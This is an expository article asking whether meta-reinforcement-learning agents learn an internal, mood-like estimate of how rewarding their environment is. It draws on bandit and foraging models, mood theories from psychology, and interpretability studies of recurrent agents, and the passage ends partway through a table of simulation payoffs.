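# Do meta-reinforcement-learning agents learn an internal estimate of how favourable their environment is?

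## What meta-reinforcement learning is and what would count as a mood in it

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an artificial agent by reward on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In one common form, the agent adapts with no further change to its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Such an agent has to work out from the rewards it receives what sort of task it faces. Some psychologists and biologists describe mood in a similar way, as a slowly changing estimate of how favourable the current environment is, which affects behaviour well beyond the events that caused it. It is an open question whether meta-RL agents develop such an estimate when nobody has built one in or rewarded them for having one, and whether it would affect them as a mood affects an animal. No published study appears to have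 tested the whole claim in a single agent, so the evidence comes from studies that test parts of it.

### Reward, policy, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

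The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its present policy. An action has a value too: the same forecast, on the assumption that the agent takes that action first. A prediction error is the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a slot machine has been paying 6 points and now pays 10, the error is +4. For tasks with many steps, Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives the general form, the temporal-difference error:

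$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $V$ is the value of a situation and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to future rewards. The error is positive when the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation exceeds the value predicted beforehand.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the situation, so it measures how much better that action is than what the agent typically does there. Many modern agents use an actor-critic method, in which the network produces both a policy (the actor) and a value forecast (the critic). Training makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic's forecast.

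### A recurrent agent at two slot machines

The standard toy problem is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines that each pay 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The player does not know the probabilities and has to find the better machine while losing as little as possible on the worse one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small recurrent network on this problem for 20,000 episodes. For each episode of 100 pulls, they drew two new payout probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and held them fixed.

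A single pull goes like this. The network takes in its last action, the last reward and the number of the pull (in tasks with something to look at, it also takes in the current observation). It combines these inputs with its hidden state, the activity it has carried over from the previous step, and so arrives at a new hidden state. From the new hidden state it computes a probability for each machine and a value output, its forecast of reward to come. The program samples a machine from those probabilities, the machine pays or does not, and the result feeds into the next pull. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

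$$\phi_t = f_\theta(s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, \phi_{t-1})$$

with $\theta$ for the weights and $\phi$ for the hidden state.

The agent learns in two loops. In the outer loop, a conventional algorithm (here, actor-critic) changes the weights slowly over thousands of episodes. In the inner loop, the agent adapts within a single episode as its hidden state changes from pull to pull. To isolate the inner loop, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero and ran the agent on 300 new episodes. It still learned to favour the better machine. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, its losses were smaller than those of Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known bandit algorithms, but larger than those of Gittins indices, the optimal method for this problem. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. So once the weights are frozen, all the agent's information about its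 two machines is in the hidden state and comes from the rewards.

The inner loop can also pick up properties of the environment as a whole. In another experiment, the payout probabilities shifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and the agent could tell which kind it was in only from its reward history. When Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to its choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes. Volatility is different from generosity, though, and this evidence comes only from the agent's behaviour.

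Beck and colleagues formalise this as a partially observed problem in which the identity of the task is a hidden part of the state. The best policy needs either the whole history or a summary that keeps everything relevant. One such summary is the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible tasks given everything observed so far. For the bandit, it is a distribution over pairs of payout probabilities. One could calculate from it how well the machines pay overall, but a network can play well using a cruder summary and may never compute that figure.

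Some meta-RL methods change the weights again for each new task instead of adapting through a hidden state. For agents that adapt with frozen weights, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the recurrent network as the default choice. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace a later move to transformers, including DeepMind's large Adaptive Agent. A transformer attends to a stored record of past steps, so researchers looking for a mood in one would have to examine the activity it computes from that record.

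### Mood as an estimate of how favourable things are

Biologists distinguish mood from emotion mainly by its longer duration and looser tie to any one cause. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, treat emotions as detectors. An animal that hears a rustle in the leaves needs a threshold for reacting, because the rustle may or may not be a predator. In their account, mood sums up recent experience and shifts such thresholds. A run of rewards makes the animal readier to pursue the next faint sign of reward, and a run of failures makes it slower to try. This is useful because environments are autocorrelated, meaning that tomorrow tends to resemble today, and it is most useful when the resemblance is moderate. Carrying a mood over would be useless if one day's conditions didn't help predict the next day's, and unnecessary if conditions never changed,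 because the animal could then set its thresholds once for life.

Nettle and Bateson use separate thresholds for reward and threat, so an animal can be depressed without being anxious. Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*, also arrive at two dimensions, expectation and preparedness, from a model of optimal choices between approach and withdrawal. A single number for how good the environment is would therefore be at most part of a mood. That part has an obvious counterpart in a bandit player, which collects rewards and faces no predators.

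Such accounts do not depend on the animal feeling anything. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, define affective states as those brought about by rewards and punishers, and use "mood-like states" for those that arise as experience accumulates. They do so because whether an animal feels these states is a separate and harder question. Moods in a network should likewise be defined without assuming that the network feels them.

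The theories part company over what exactly the mood variable measures. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, start from an experiment in which people chose between sure sums and gambles and rated their happiness every two or three trials. The ratings depended on whether outcomes beat expectations, and cumulative earnings mattered little. The result held up in a smartphone version with 18,420 players. They propose that mood is a running average of recent prediction errors, which they call momentum:

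$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,\big((r - v) - m\big)$$

where $r - v$ is the latest surprise and $\eta$ sets how fast old surprises fade. Their example is an animal among fruit trees. If rain has made every tree more productive, the animal meets one pleasant surprise after another, its mood rises, and the good mood makes each further fruit count for more. Its expectations for all the trees then catch up faster than if it learned about each tree separately.

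Daniel Bennett, Guy Davidson and Yael Niv replaced surprises with advantages, which measure how much better the agent's actions are than its usual ones. Mood then becomes a leaky sum of advantages, in which older entries fade. *The pursuit of happiness* presents both versions as measures of whether an environment is improving or worsening. Such measures need not indicate how good the environment is.

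Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) contrast two types of mood model in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*. In models driven by prediction errors, mood converges on the rate of change of reward. Their own model, MAGNETO, updates mood from the net value of actions (reward minus cost), and mood then converges on the average availability of reward. Only the second type matches the idea of mood as an estimate of how favourable the environment is.

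### Level, surprise and advantage in numbers

Richness is how much reward an environment offers overall, whichever option the agent picks. For two machines, it is the average of their rewards. It differs from the average reward rate, which is the reward an agent collects per unit of time, because a good player collects more than the machines' average. A small calculation shows how richness differs from the two candidates for mood.

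In this example, the machines pay points, and after each pull the player sees what both of them paid. The player expects each machine to repeat its last payout. It chooses by tossing a coin, which picks the left machine four times in a row. The first pull only sets expectations. For the other three, the surprise is the left machine's payout minus its previous payout, and the advantage is the left machine's expected payout minus the average expected payout of the two machines. Both running figures start at zero and move halfway towards each new entry, which is the momentum rule with $\eta = 0.5$.

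| Environment | Left pays | Right pays | Average payout (richness) | Running surprise | Running advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, getting worse | 19, 18, 17, 16 | 17, 16, 15, 14 | 16.5 | −0.875 | +0.875 |
| Poor, getting better | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | +0.875 | −0.875 |
| Rich and steady | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the rich but declining environment, every surprise is −1, so momentum is low even though the player is earning a lot. The player's running advantage is positive because the coin kept landing on the better machine. In the poor but improving environment, the player earns little and momentum is high, but the running advantage is negative because the choices were bad. The steady environment is the richest, but both mood variables stay at zero. This fits the observation, which Eldar and colleagues cite in support of their account, that happiness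 gradually returns to its baseline even after a lottery win.

Advantage compares an action with what the agent usually does, so a player that always pulls the left machine has an advantage of zero on every pull, whether its environment is rich or poor.

The signal that trains an actor-critic agent mixes the two mood variables. In a bandit, where a pull has no effect on later payouts, the reward minus the value of the situation splits exactly into two terms:

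$$r - V = (r - Q_a) + (Q_a - V)$$

$Q_a$ is the expected payout of the chosen machine. The first bracket is the surprise about that machine, and the second is the advantage of choosing it. In both of the changing environments above, the two cancel on every pull, so the training signal is always zero. Finding a trace of this signal in a network would not cleanly identify either mood variable or provide any information about richness.

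In people, most of the laboratory evidence links mood more closely to surprise than to the level of reward. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports a larger weight on prediction errors than on expected value across laboratory, online and clinical datasets. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports that, in a task where the size of the reward was irrelevant to what people had to learn, happiness followed the information relevant to learning and was not affected by the rewards themselves. These are ratings of momentary happiness in short games, and a mood that lasts for days could work differently. Still, an agent with an excellent estimate of richness might have no counterpart to what these people were reporting. A favourability estimate, meaning an internal variable that tracks the richness of the current environment,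 is mood on the average-reward theory but at most one ingredient of mood on the momentum theory.

### Four tests

Suppose a researcher trains the bandit agent, freezes it, and finds a pattern in its hidden state that is stronger in generous episodes. The researcher would need four more findings to call the pattern a mood.

To count as a mood, an internal state would first have to track richness, the average payout probability of the available machines, and not just something correlated with it. For example, a pair of machines that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a richness of 0.5, while a pair that both pay with probability 0.9 has a richness of 0.9. The best machine is equally good in each pair, so a player that has found it will earn about the same, and the agent's value output should be about the same too. A pair at 0.5 and 0.5 has the same richness as the first pair but a much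 worse best machine. An experiment needs both kinds of comparison, and many familiar designs lack them. In four of the five families of bandits that Wang and colleagues used, one machine's probability was one minus the other's, which fixes richness at 0.5 in every episode. Jensen reproduced the agent and showed that its average hidden state moved to different regions for different payout probabilities. That analysis also set the second probability to one minus the first, so the regions can only reflect which machine paid better and by how much, not differences in richness.

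Slowness is needed because the network receives the last reward as an input at every step. Rewards are more frequent in rich environments, so a variable that simply copied the last reward would correlate with richness and could pass a careless test of content. A mood has to integrate over many outcomes. The models that Carrillo and colleagues fitted to people's mood ratings contain a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. At 0.5, an outcome five trials back has about 3% of the weight of the latest one; at 0.9 it has 59%. Their control model, in which only the last feedback counts, could also be used for a network. Wang and colleagues reset the hidden state at the start of each 100-pull episode, so no mood in their agent could last longer than that. Where payouts stay the same throughout an episode, a good estimate of richness should settle and then barely move, so the experimenter has to change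 the environment partway through to see it rise and fall.

A mood is broader than an opinion about one thing. If a pattern in the hidden state only makes the agent more likely to pull the left machine, it is a value for the left machine, however slowly it changes. Nettle and Bateson say that a state must spill over into other times and contexts to count as a mood. Paul and Mendl report a definition of emotion in animals, applied even to fruit flies, that lists generalisation and persistence among its four components. The plain bandit cannot test for breadth, because choosing a machine is all the agent does. Testing for it requires a task with several separate behaviours, such as how fast the agent works, how readily it tries something new and how it treats an ambiguous cue. To count as a mood, one variable would have to shift several of these in the direction that a rich environment warrants.

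The last requirement is that the variable has a causal role in the agent's behaviour. Researchers often find variables in a network by decoding, which means predicting a quantity from the network's activity. Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In actor-critic agents, training requires the hidden state to support a value output that estimates future reward, but the trained agent does not need this output to select actions. The hidden state could therefore contain information about the environment's richness that has no effect on what the agent does.

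To test whether mood affects people's choices, experimenters can change the mood and observe the choices. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Later they chose between machines from the two sets. Among participants who reported high emotional instability, those who had won on the wheel preferred the second set and those who had lost preferred the first, although the wheel had no effect on how well any machine paid. In a network, the experimenter can intervene more directly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden state while keeping the history of rewards the same. If a push towards "rich" makes the agent behave as it does after a run of good luck, and a random push of equal size does not, the variable affects the agent's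 behaviour.

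## When theory predicts an internal estimate of richness

Training by reward should give an agent an estimate of richness only if the estimate helps it earn more reward or predict how much it will earn. Whether it does depends on the tasks, and in simple cases one can work out the answer by hand before training a network.

### The hidden state as a belief about the task

In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) treat the identity of the task as a hidden part of the state, as Beck and colleagues do. They write the state as $s_t = (o_t, i_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation and $i_t$ is the identity of the current task. The agent receives only $o_t$ and has to learn about $i_t$ from the results of its own actions.

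Bayes' rule makes the best use of those results. For a bandit whose payouts stay the same throughout the task, the update after pulling machine $a$ and receiving reward $r$ is

$$b_{\text{new}}(i) \propto P(r \mid i, a)\; b_{\text{old}}(i)$$

Bayes' rule updates the belief by multiplying each task's old probability $b_{\text{old}}(i)$ by the probability that the task would have produced the reward just received, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, call this belief a minimally sufficient statistic because it keeps only the information from the history that bears on future decisions. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the belief in the definition of the problem by combining it with the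 ordinary state, so the agent's situation consists of where it is and how probable each task is.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why ordinary training should push a recurrent network towards computing a belief, even though nobody instructs it to. The simplest example is a coin with a different, unknown bias in each training episode, every bias being equally likely. The network is given the tosses so far and predicts the next one. Among the episodes that open with two heads and a tail, coins that favour heads are over-represented, and the next toss comes up heads 60% of the time. Training for accurate predictions therefore drives the network's prediction after that opening towards 0.6, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. The two agree because the mix of coins among episodes with the same opening already matches the Bayesian posterior,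 so the network only has to fit the averages.

For this task a network needs to remember only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same hidden state. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 recurrent cells on the coin and found that its hidden states formed a lattice much like the one the counts form. They add that nothing in the training objective forces a network to keep only the counts, and trained networks often keep distinctions that make no difference to the task. Kuo and colleagues likewise note that meta-RL agents can act almost optimally without forming compact belief states. For agents that act as well as predict, the argument also assumes that training reaches the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. On small bandits, at least, trained agents come close.

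Some methods include a separate component that represents the agent's belief about the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts one such method, VariBAD, with plain recurrent agents, which infer the task implicitly. Only agents that infer the task implicitly can show whether an estimate develops without being built in.

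Alver and Precup tested the belief account by replacing an agent's memory of earlier episodes with the identity of the task. In their set-up, a trial consists of several short episodes on the same task, and the standard agent keeps its hidden state throughout the trial. For a control agent, they reset the hidden state between episodes but included the task's identity in the observation from the second episode onwards. If the belief account is right, the task's identity is the only information worth carrying over between episodes.

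In the first test, one of two machines always gave 1 point and the other always gave none, and the agent had 10 pulls. Both agents pulled a random machine first and the better one from then on, averaging 9.5 points. In the second test, a goal lay at the left or the right end of a corridor, and the agent had two attempts to reach it. Both agents searched on the first attempt and walked straight to the goal on the second, averaging 15.5 steps to the goal.

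The match is good evidence that whatever the standard agent carries between episodes is as useful to it as the identity of the task. It is weaker evidence that the agent holds a belief in the form of a graded probability, because one informative outcome settles each of these tasks and a correct belief therefore only takes the values one half, zero and one. Alver and Precup also compared behaviour and did not examine the hidden states. The experiment supports the general account, but it does not test whether agents estimate richness, because neither environment has a richer and a poorer version. One machine always pays, and the corridor always holds one goal worth 10 points.

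They use the account to explain failures that other researchers had reported. An agent trained to run a simulated ant robot forwards could not run it backwards, because running backwards was not among its training tasks and so was not a possibility its belief included. By the same reasoning, the belief of an agent trained only in generous worlds would not include the possibility of a poor one. They also attribute poor performance under sparse rewards to a lack of evidence for updating the belief. That holds only if every candidate task predicts no reward at that point. In their own bandit, a payout of zero identifies the right machine as surely as a payout of one.

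### Rich worlds, poor worlds and untried arms

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be placed in a rich world or a poor one, and the two look the same. Each world has many slot machines, or arms. A good arm gives 0.8 points on every pull and a bad arm gives 0.2, so one pull is enough to tell them apart. Each arm is good with probability 3/4 in a rich world and 1/4 in a poor one.

Before the first pull, any arm is good with probability 1/2 and pays 0.50 on average. The agent now tries three arms and finds that all three are bad. That happens with probability 1/64 in a rich world and 27/64 in a poor one, so the chance that this world is rich has dropped to 1/28. An arm that the agent has not tried is now good with probability

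$$\frac{1}{28}\cdot\frac{3}{4} + \frac{27}{28}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{15}{56} \approx 0.27$$

and its expected payoff is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.27, or about 0.36.

In a second version, each arm is good with probability 1/2 independently of the others, so there are no rich or poor worlds. The first arm is as likely to be good as before, but finding a bad arm is no longer evidence about the others.

| Bad arms found so far | Chance that the world is rich (linked arms) | Expected payoff of an untried arm (linked arms) | Expected payoff of an untried arm (independent arms) |
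|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/28 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

This changes what the agent should do. Suppose it has found three bad arms, has four pulls left, and can also pull a safe arm that it knows gives a reward of 0.6. Pulling the safe arm all four times gives 2.40. If the arms are independent, trying a new arm gives 2.65 on average, because half the time the new arm gives 0.8 on all four pulls. If the arms are linked, trying a new arm gives only 2.32 on average, so the agent should pull the safe arm.

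So an agent that plays the linked worlds well needs something in its hidden state that works like the probability that the world is rich. As with the coin, it can learn this without anyone labelling the worlds. Among training episodes that open with three bad arms, 27 in 28 are in poor worlds and a fourth arm pays 0.36 on average, so the outer loop will make the agent less inclined to try one. The resulting estimate is modestly broad, because it applies to every untried arm at once. It stops mattering once the agent has tried all the arms and knows what each one pays.

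Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, treat estimating the value of an untried option as a problem of induction. Induction from other options works only where options in the same environment tend to resemble one another. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that when arms are independent, an agent need only remember the number of successes and failures for each arm. A favourability estimate would add nothing to those counts.

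This complicates the test of content, because a decoder trained on the hidden state could succeed by combining the per-arm counts into a figure for overall richness, even if the network never combines them. The first experiment of Wang and colleagues has this problem because it drew the two payout probabilities independently. Their linked pairs don't help either, since richness is the same in every pair. An agent has a reason to keep a separate estimate only when its options are rich or poor together.

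### When to leave a patch

Foraging gives another reason to track how good the environment is. A forager depletes its patch as it eats, and reaching the next patch takes time. According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), the best time to leave is when the patch's reward rate has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. Zalabak et al. (2026) point out that the forager can follow this rule by tracking one variable, the average reward rate it has experienced.

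*The exploration-exploitation trade-off in a foraging task* writes that average as $E/T$, where $E$ is the food taken from a patch and $T$ is the travel time plus the time spent in the patch. Suppose that the reward per step starts at 1 and decays as $e^{-0.01n}$ after $n$ steps. The total after $n$ steps is then about $100\,(1 - e^{-0.01n})$. With a journey of $t$ steps between patches, the forager should leave when

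$$e^{-0.01n} = \frac{100\,(1 - e^{-0.01n})}{t + n}$$

If the journey takes 50 steps, the forager should leave at about step 86, when the patch yields 0.42 per step. If it takes 100 steps, the forager should stay until about step 115, when the patch yields 0.32. The patches are the same in both environments, but the longer journey lowers the average reward per step, which makes it worth staying longer in each patch.

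Other decisions depend on the same average. If the forager finds an unusual patch that starts at 0.6 per step, it should stay for about 35 steps in the first environment and about 64 in the second. If it passes a snack worth 2 points that takes 5 steps to eat, or 0.4 per step, it should skip the snack in the first environment and eat it in the second. The average affects all these choices because it measures the reward the forager gives up with each step it spends, so this worked example comes closer than the other to the breadth of a mood.

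*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* calls this average the overall richness of the environment, but the two differ, because a forager that stays too long in every patch gets a lower average than the environment could give it.

In some foraging tasks, an agent could also behave perfectly without an estimate of richness. If every patch yields twice as much reward, both sides of the equation double and the best leaving time stays at step 86, so an agent whose environments differ only in reward size could count steps. Zalabak et al. note that in most experiments all the patches share the same statistics, so a single stable threshold works across them. A meta-RL agent could store such a threshold in its weights. It would need its hidden state to set the threshold only if environments differed between episodes in some way it discovers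 by foraging, such as the travel time between patches.

The theorem also leaves out how the forager learns the average. It assumes the forager already knows its habitat, and does not explain how an animal could arrive at the best behaviour (Eliassen, 2009). A meta-RL agent would have to do this learning in its inner loop, and researchers have trained agents on patch tasks to see what they do.

### What the value output adds

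An actor-critic agent might track richness even when no choice depends on it, because its critic also uses the hidden state to predict future reward. The critic makes only one prediction for each hidden state, so histories that require different predictions must lead to different hidden states. Whenever tasks differ in richness and the difference affects future reward, an accurate critic therefore needs information about richness in the hidden state.

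In a bandit with a single arm, the agent can only pull that arm, so it has no policy to learn. But suppose the arm's payout probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each episode. After 7 wins in 8 pulls, with 92 pulls left, the right forecast is about 74 more points, and after 1 win in 8 it is about 18. To forecast correctly, the critic has to keep a running estimate of the payout probability, even though that estimate has no effect on what the agent does.

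*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of this pressure by training recurrent networks only to predict reward. The tasks came from experiments with mice in which an odour signals that a drop of liquid is coming. In the harder task, 10% of odours led to nothing, so the network had to infer from the elapsed time whether a reward was still on its way. A linear readout of the true belief state from the trained networks' activity explained 61% of the variance in the easier task and 67% in the harder one, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The networks therefore came to represent a belief state with 25 components better, although they were trained to predict only a single number at each moment.

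However, the networks resembled the belief state only if they had enough units, and smaller networks estimated value just as well without resembling it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks to forecast the return of each action in mazes and on a simulated mountain. As training went on, the hidden states carried more information about the variables that mattered for control and less about those that did not. A critic also needs to forecast only the agent's own return, which can be the same in two environments that differ in richness.

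The action output may ignore whatever the critic needs. Agents commonly choose by giving each action a score $q$ and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Adding the same amount $c$ to every score changes nothing, because $c$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{q_a + c}}{\sum_b e^{q_b + c}} = \frac{e^{q_a}}{\sum_b e^{q_b}}$$

If a richer environment makes every action better by the same amount, an agent's forecast of reward should rise but its behaviour should not change. Richness affects choice when it raises the value of some options more than others, as it does for untried bandit arms and for foraging patches other than the current one.

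Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the split between value and policy with a video game called Ninja. Two levels open with scenes that call for the same move, to the right, but a trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and later rewards are discounted, so the two opening scenes have different values. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, the values are about 7.9 and 6.1. To predict them correctly, the network has to recognise the level, perhaps by its background colour, which has no bearing on the move. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the value needs more information than the policy, and they train separate networks for the two.

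*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) extends the argument with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for accepting and one for rejecting. An ideal critic has to distinguish every possible value, which depends on how many parts are left, and its internal states alone don't contain enough information to choose correctly. Garcin and colleagues also measured the difference in trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, by comparing agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. The separate critic carried 35% more information than the shared network about which level the agent was playing, and the separate actor carried 20% less.

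These agents see their surroundings on a screen and don't have to infer them from reward, so the percentages will not carry over to a meta-RL agent. A bigger problem for decoding is that the separate actor also carried 37% more information about value than the shared network, although nothing in its training required it. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the situations the agent visited during training, which contained more information about value. So even an actor with no critic attached can contain a decodable forecast for reasons that have little to do with choosing actions.

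In the bandit agent of Wang and colleagues, the actor and the critic share the same 48 recurrent units, and the balance of their training signals determines how much of that capacity serves each. If the critic's signal dominates, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shared activity may become good for predicting value and poor for improving the policy. Wang and colleagues gave the critic's loss a weight of 0.05 in their bandit experiments and 0.4 in a task with images. A larger weight would presumably make the hidden state represent expected earnings more clearly, without making the agent's choices more sensitive to them.

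### How long an estimate can last

The reset that limits any mood in Wang and colleagues' agent to a single episode is part of the method. Ortega and colleagues' training procedures return the memory to the same starting value before each new task, and their derivation relies on this. Only the weights persist from task to task, and they encode the prior, meaning the mixture of tasks the agent trained on.

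An agent trained on the rich and poor worlds above therefore starts every new world with an estimated probability of 1/2 that it is rich. If its weights are frozen, it will still start at 1/2 after a hundred poor worlds in a row. An animal that had lived through a hundred bad seasons would presumably start the next with a lower estimate.

Removing the reset would not be enough to fix this. Training usually draws each task independently, so the richness of one world does not predict the richness of the next, and an agent that let one world influence its expectations of the next would get less reward. Nettle and Bateson's argument for mood assumes that present conditions moderately resemble recent ones, but in standard meta-training conditions stay the same within an episode and are unrelated between episodes. The designer also chooses where that boundary falls. Alver and Precup kept the hidden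 state through a whole trial of several episodes, so an estimate could last that long.

Within an episode, the estimate changes faster when each outcome reveals more. In the worked example, one pull identifies an arm, so the estimated probability of a rich world falls from 1/2 to 1/28 in three pulls. If instead a good arm paid 1 with probability 0.8 and a bad arm paid 1 with probability 0.2, and both otherwise paid nothing, three failures on three different arms would lower that probability only to about 0.14. With even noisier payouts, the estimate would have to average over dozens of outcomes.

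A changing world also forces the estimate to forget. The general belief update that Kuo and colleagues give includes a term for changes in the hidden situation between steps. If the world switches between rich and poor with probability $s$ before each pull, that term becomes

$$b' = (1 - s)\,b + s\,(1 - b)$$

where $b$ is the probability that the world is rich. In the absence of new evidence, the distance between $b$ and 1/2 shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2s$ at each pull. If the chance of a switch is 2%, half the distance has gone after 17 pulls, and if it is 0.2%, after 173. A slow, mood-like estimate is the best policy's own choice of memory when the world changes rarely and single outcomes reveal little. The agent can learn the right rate of forgetting only if its training episodes are long enough to include the changes. Ortega and colleagues warn that on sequences longer than those in training,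 the accuracy of the learned updates depends on how well the network generalises.

Ortega and colleagues also describe how an agent could meta-learn without resets. If an agent keeps updating its weights on one endless stream of data and has only a finite number of memory states, it must return to some memory state repeatedly. Each return works like a reset, and the data up to the next return works like an episode, with the condition of the world at the moment of return as the hidden task. Such an agent could in principle acquire expectations that outlast any episode a designer would have set. They caution, however, that designers cannot easily control what the agent meta-learns.

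## Experiments that read the internal state of small recurrent agents

Several groups have trained small recurrent agents on bandits and similar games, frozen the weights and examined the agents' internal activity. They were looking for action values, hidden task rules or Bayesian beliefs, and none set out to find an estimate of how favourable the environment was. Their results are relevant to that question only if some of the agent's environments gave more reward overall than others, and in many of these experiments every environment gave the same amount.

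### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learning system

In the standard account of reward learning in the brain, neurons that release dopamine broadcast a prediction error, which strengthens or weakens connections until rewarded actions become more likely. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, point out a puzzle for this account, which is that the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and control, appears to learn from reward by itself. Its neurons track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of the options through changes in their activity, without needing connections to change.

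Their explanation is that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal system, with dopamine driving the outer loop and prefrontal activity implementing the inner loop. If this is right, finding a favourability estimate in trained agents would be a reason to look for one in the prefrontal cortex of animals.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested the idea by simulating six published experiments on monkeys, rats and people. They used a recurrent actor-critic agent like the one that played bandits in the 2016 study, and again froze its weights before testing. In three of the simulations they also examined what the hidden state contained.

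### What the hidden units encoded

The first simulation copies an experiment in which monkeys chose between two visual targets for juice. A target becomes more likely to pay the longer it goes unchosen:

$$p(a) = 1 - \big(1 - p_0(a)\big)^{\,n(a)+1}$$

Here $p_0(a)$ is the target's baseline probability, which stays fixed for an episode of 50 to 100 trials, and $n(a)$ is the number of trials since the agent last chose it. The trained network divided its choices in rough proportion to the rewards each target yielded, as the monkeys did. Wang and Kurth-Nelson then correlated each unit's activity with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the value of the left target, holding the other factors constant, and found units that encoded each of these.

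The results can be explained without any of these units tracking how favourable the environment is overall. The values of the two targets had a correlation of −0.95, so when the left target's value was high, the right's was usually low, and a unit that encoded value was in effect encoding which side was better. A unit that encodes only the last reward changes too quickly to be an estimate of how favourable the environment is.

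The second simulation is about volatility, meaning how often payout probabilities change. In the stable half of a 200-trial episode, the better of two options paid 75% of the time. In the volatile half, the better option paid 80% of the time, but the options swapped roles every 25 trials. People who played this game learned faster from each outcome in the volatile half, which makes sense because outcomes go out of date sooner there.

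Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained their network on 40,000 episodes with shifting volatility. With its weights frozen, the network learned faster when payouts changed quickly, as in the 2016 study. This time they also examined its hidden units, and about 37% of them tracked volatility. That figure hardly changed when the analysis controlled for the last reward, the next action and the current payout probability. This check matters because volatile periods also had a slightly better best option.

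The agent's estimate of volatility is the closest thing to a mood in these simulations. Volatility is a property of the whole environment, a single outcome reveals little about it, and it affects how much the agent should learn from every outcome. So an agent trained only by reward can come to represent a slowly changing, environment-wide variable when that variable affects how it should act. The evidence that this representation controls the learning rate is weaker, because Wang and Kurth-Nelson measured the units and the learning rate separately and never altered the units to see whether the learning rate changed.

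They also report a difficulty that would affect any study of richness. Early in an episode, even an ideal Bayesian player's estimate of volatility mostly reflected the particular outcomes it had received, and carried little information about volatility itself. An early estimate of richness would presumably also be little more than a record of recent luck.

In the third simulation, the agent sees one of two cues and has to respond to it. One cue gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the roles sometimes reverse without warning. Wang and Kurth-Nelson plotted the hidden state along its first two principal components, the directions in which activity varies most. The states formed separate clusters according to which cue was currently rewarded. After a reversal, one surprising outcome was enough to move the activity from one cluster to the other, and the agent's prediction errors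 then reflected a new value for both cues, including the one it had not yet seen since the reversal. The hidden state therefore represented the situation as a whole, but which cue is rewarded has no bearing on how much reward the environment gives.

### Whether the simulated worlds differed in richness

The methods for the six simulations give the payoffs:

| Simulation | Payoffs | Richness across episodes |
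|---|---|---|
| 1. Two targets that recover when unchosen | Baseline probabilities sum to 0.5 | Baseline fixed |
| 2. Volatile choice | Probabilities sum to 1 | Fixed |
| 3. Reversing cues | One cue pays 1, the other 0 | Fixed |
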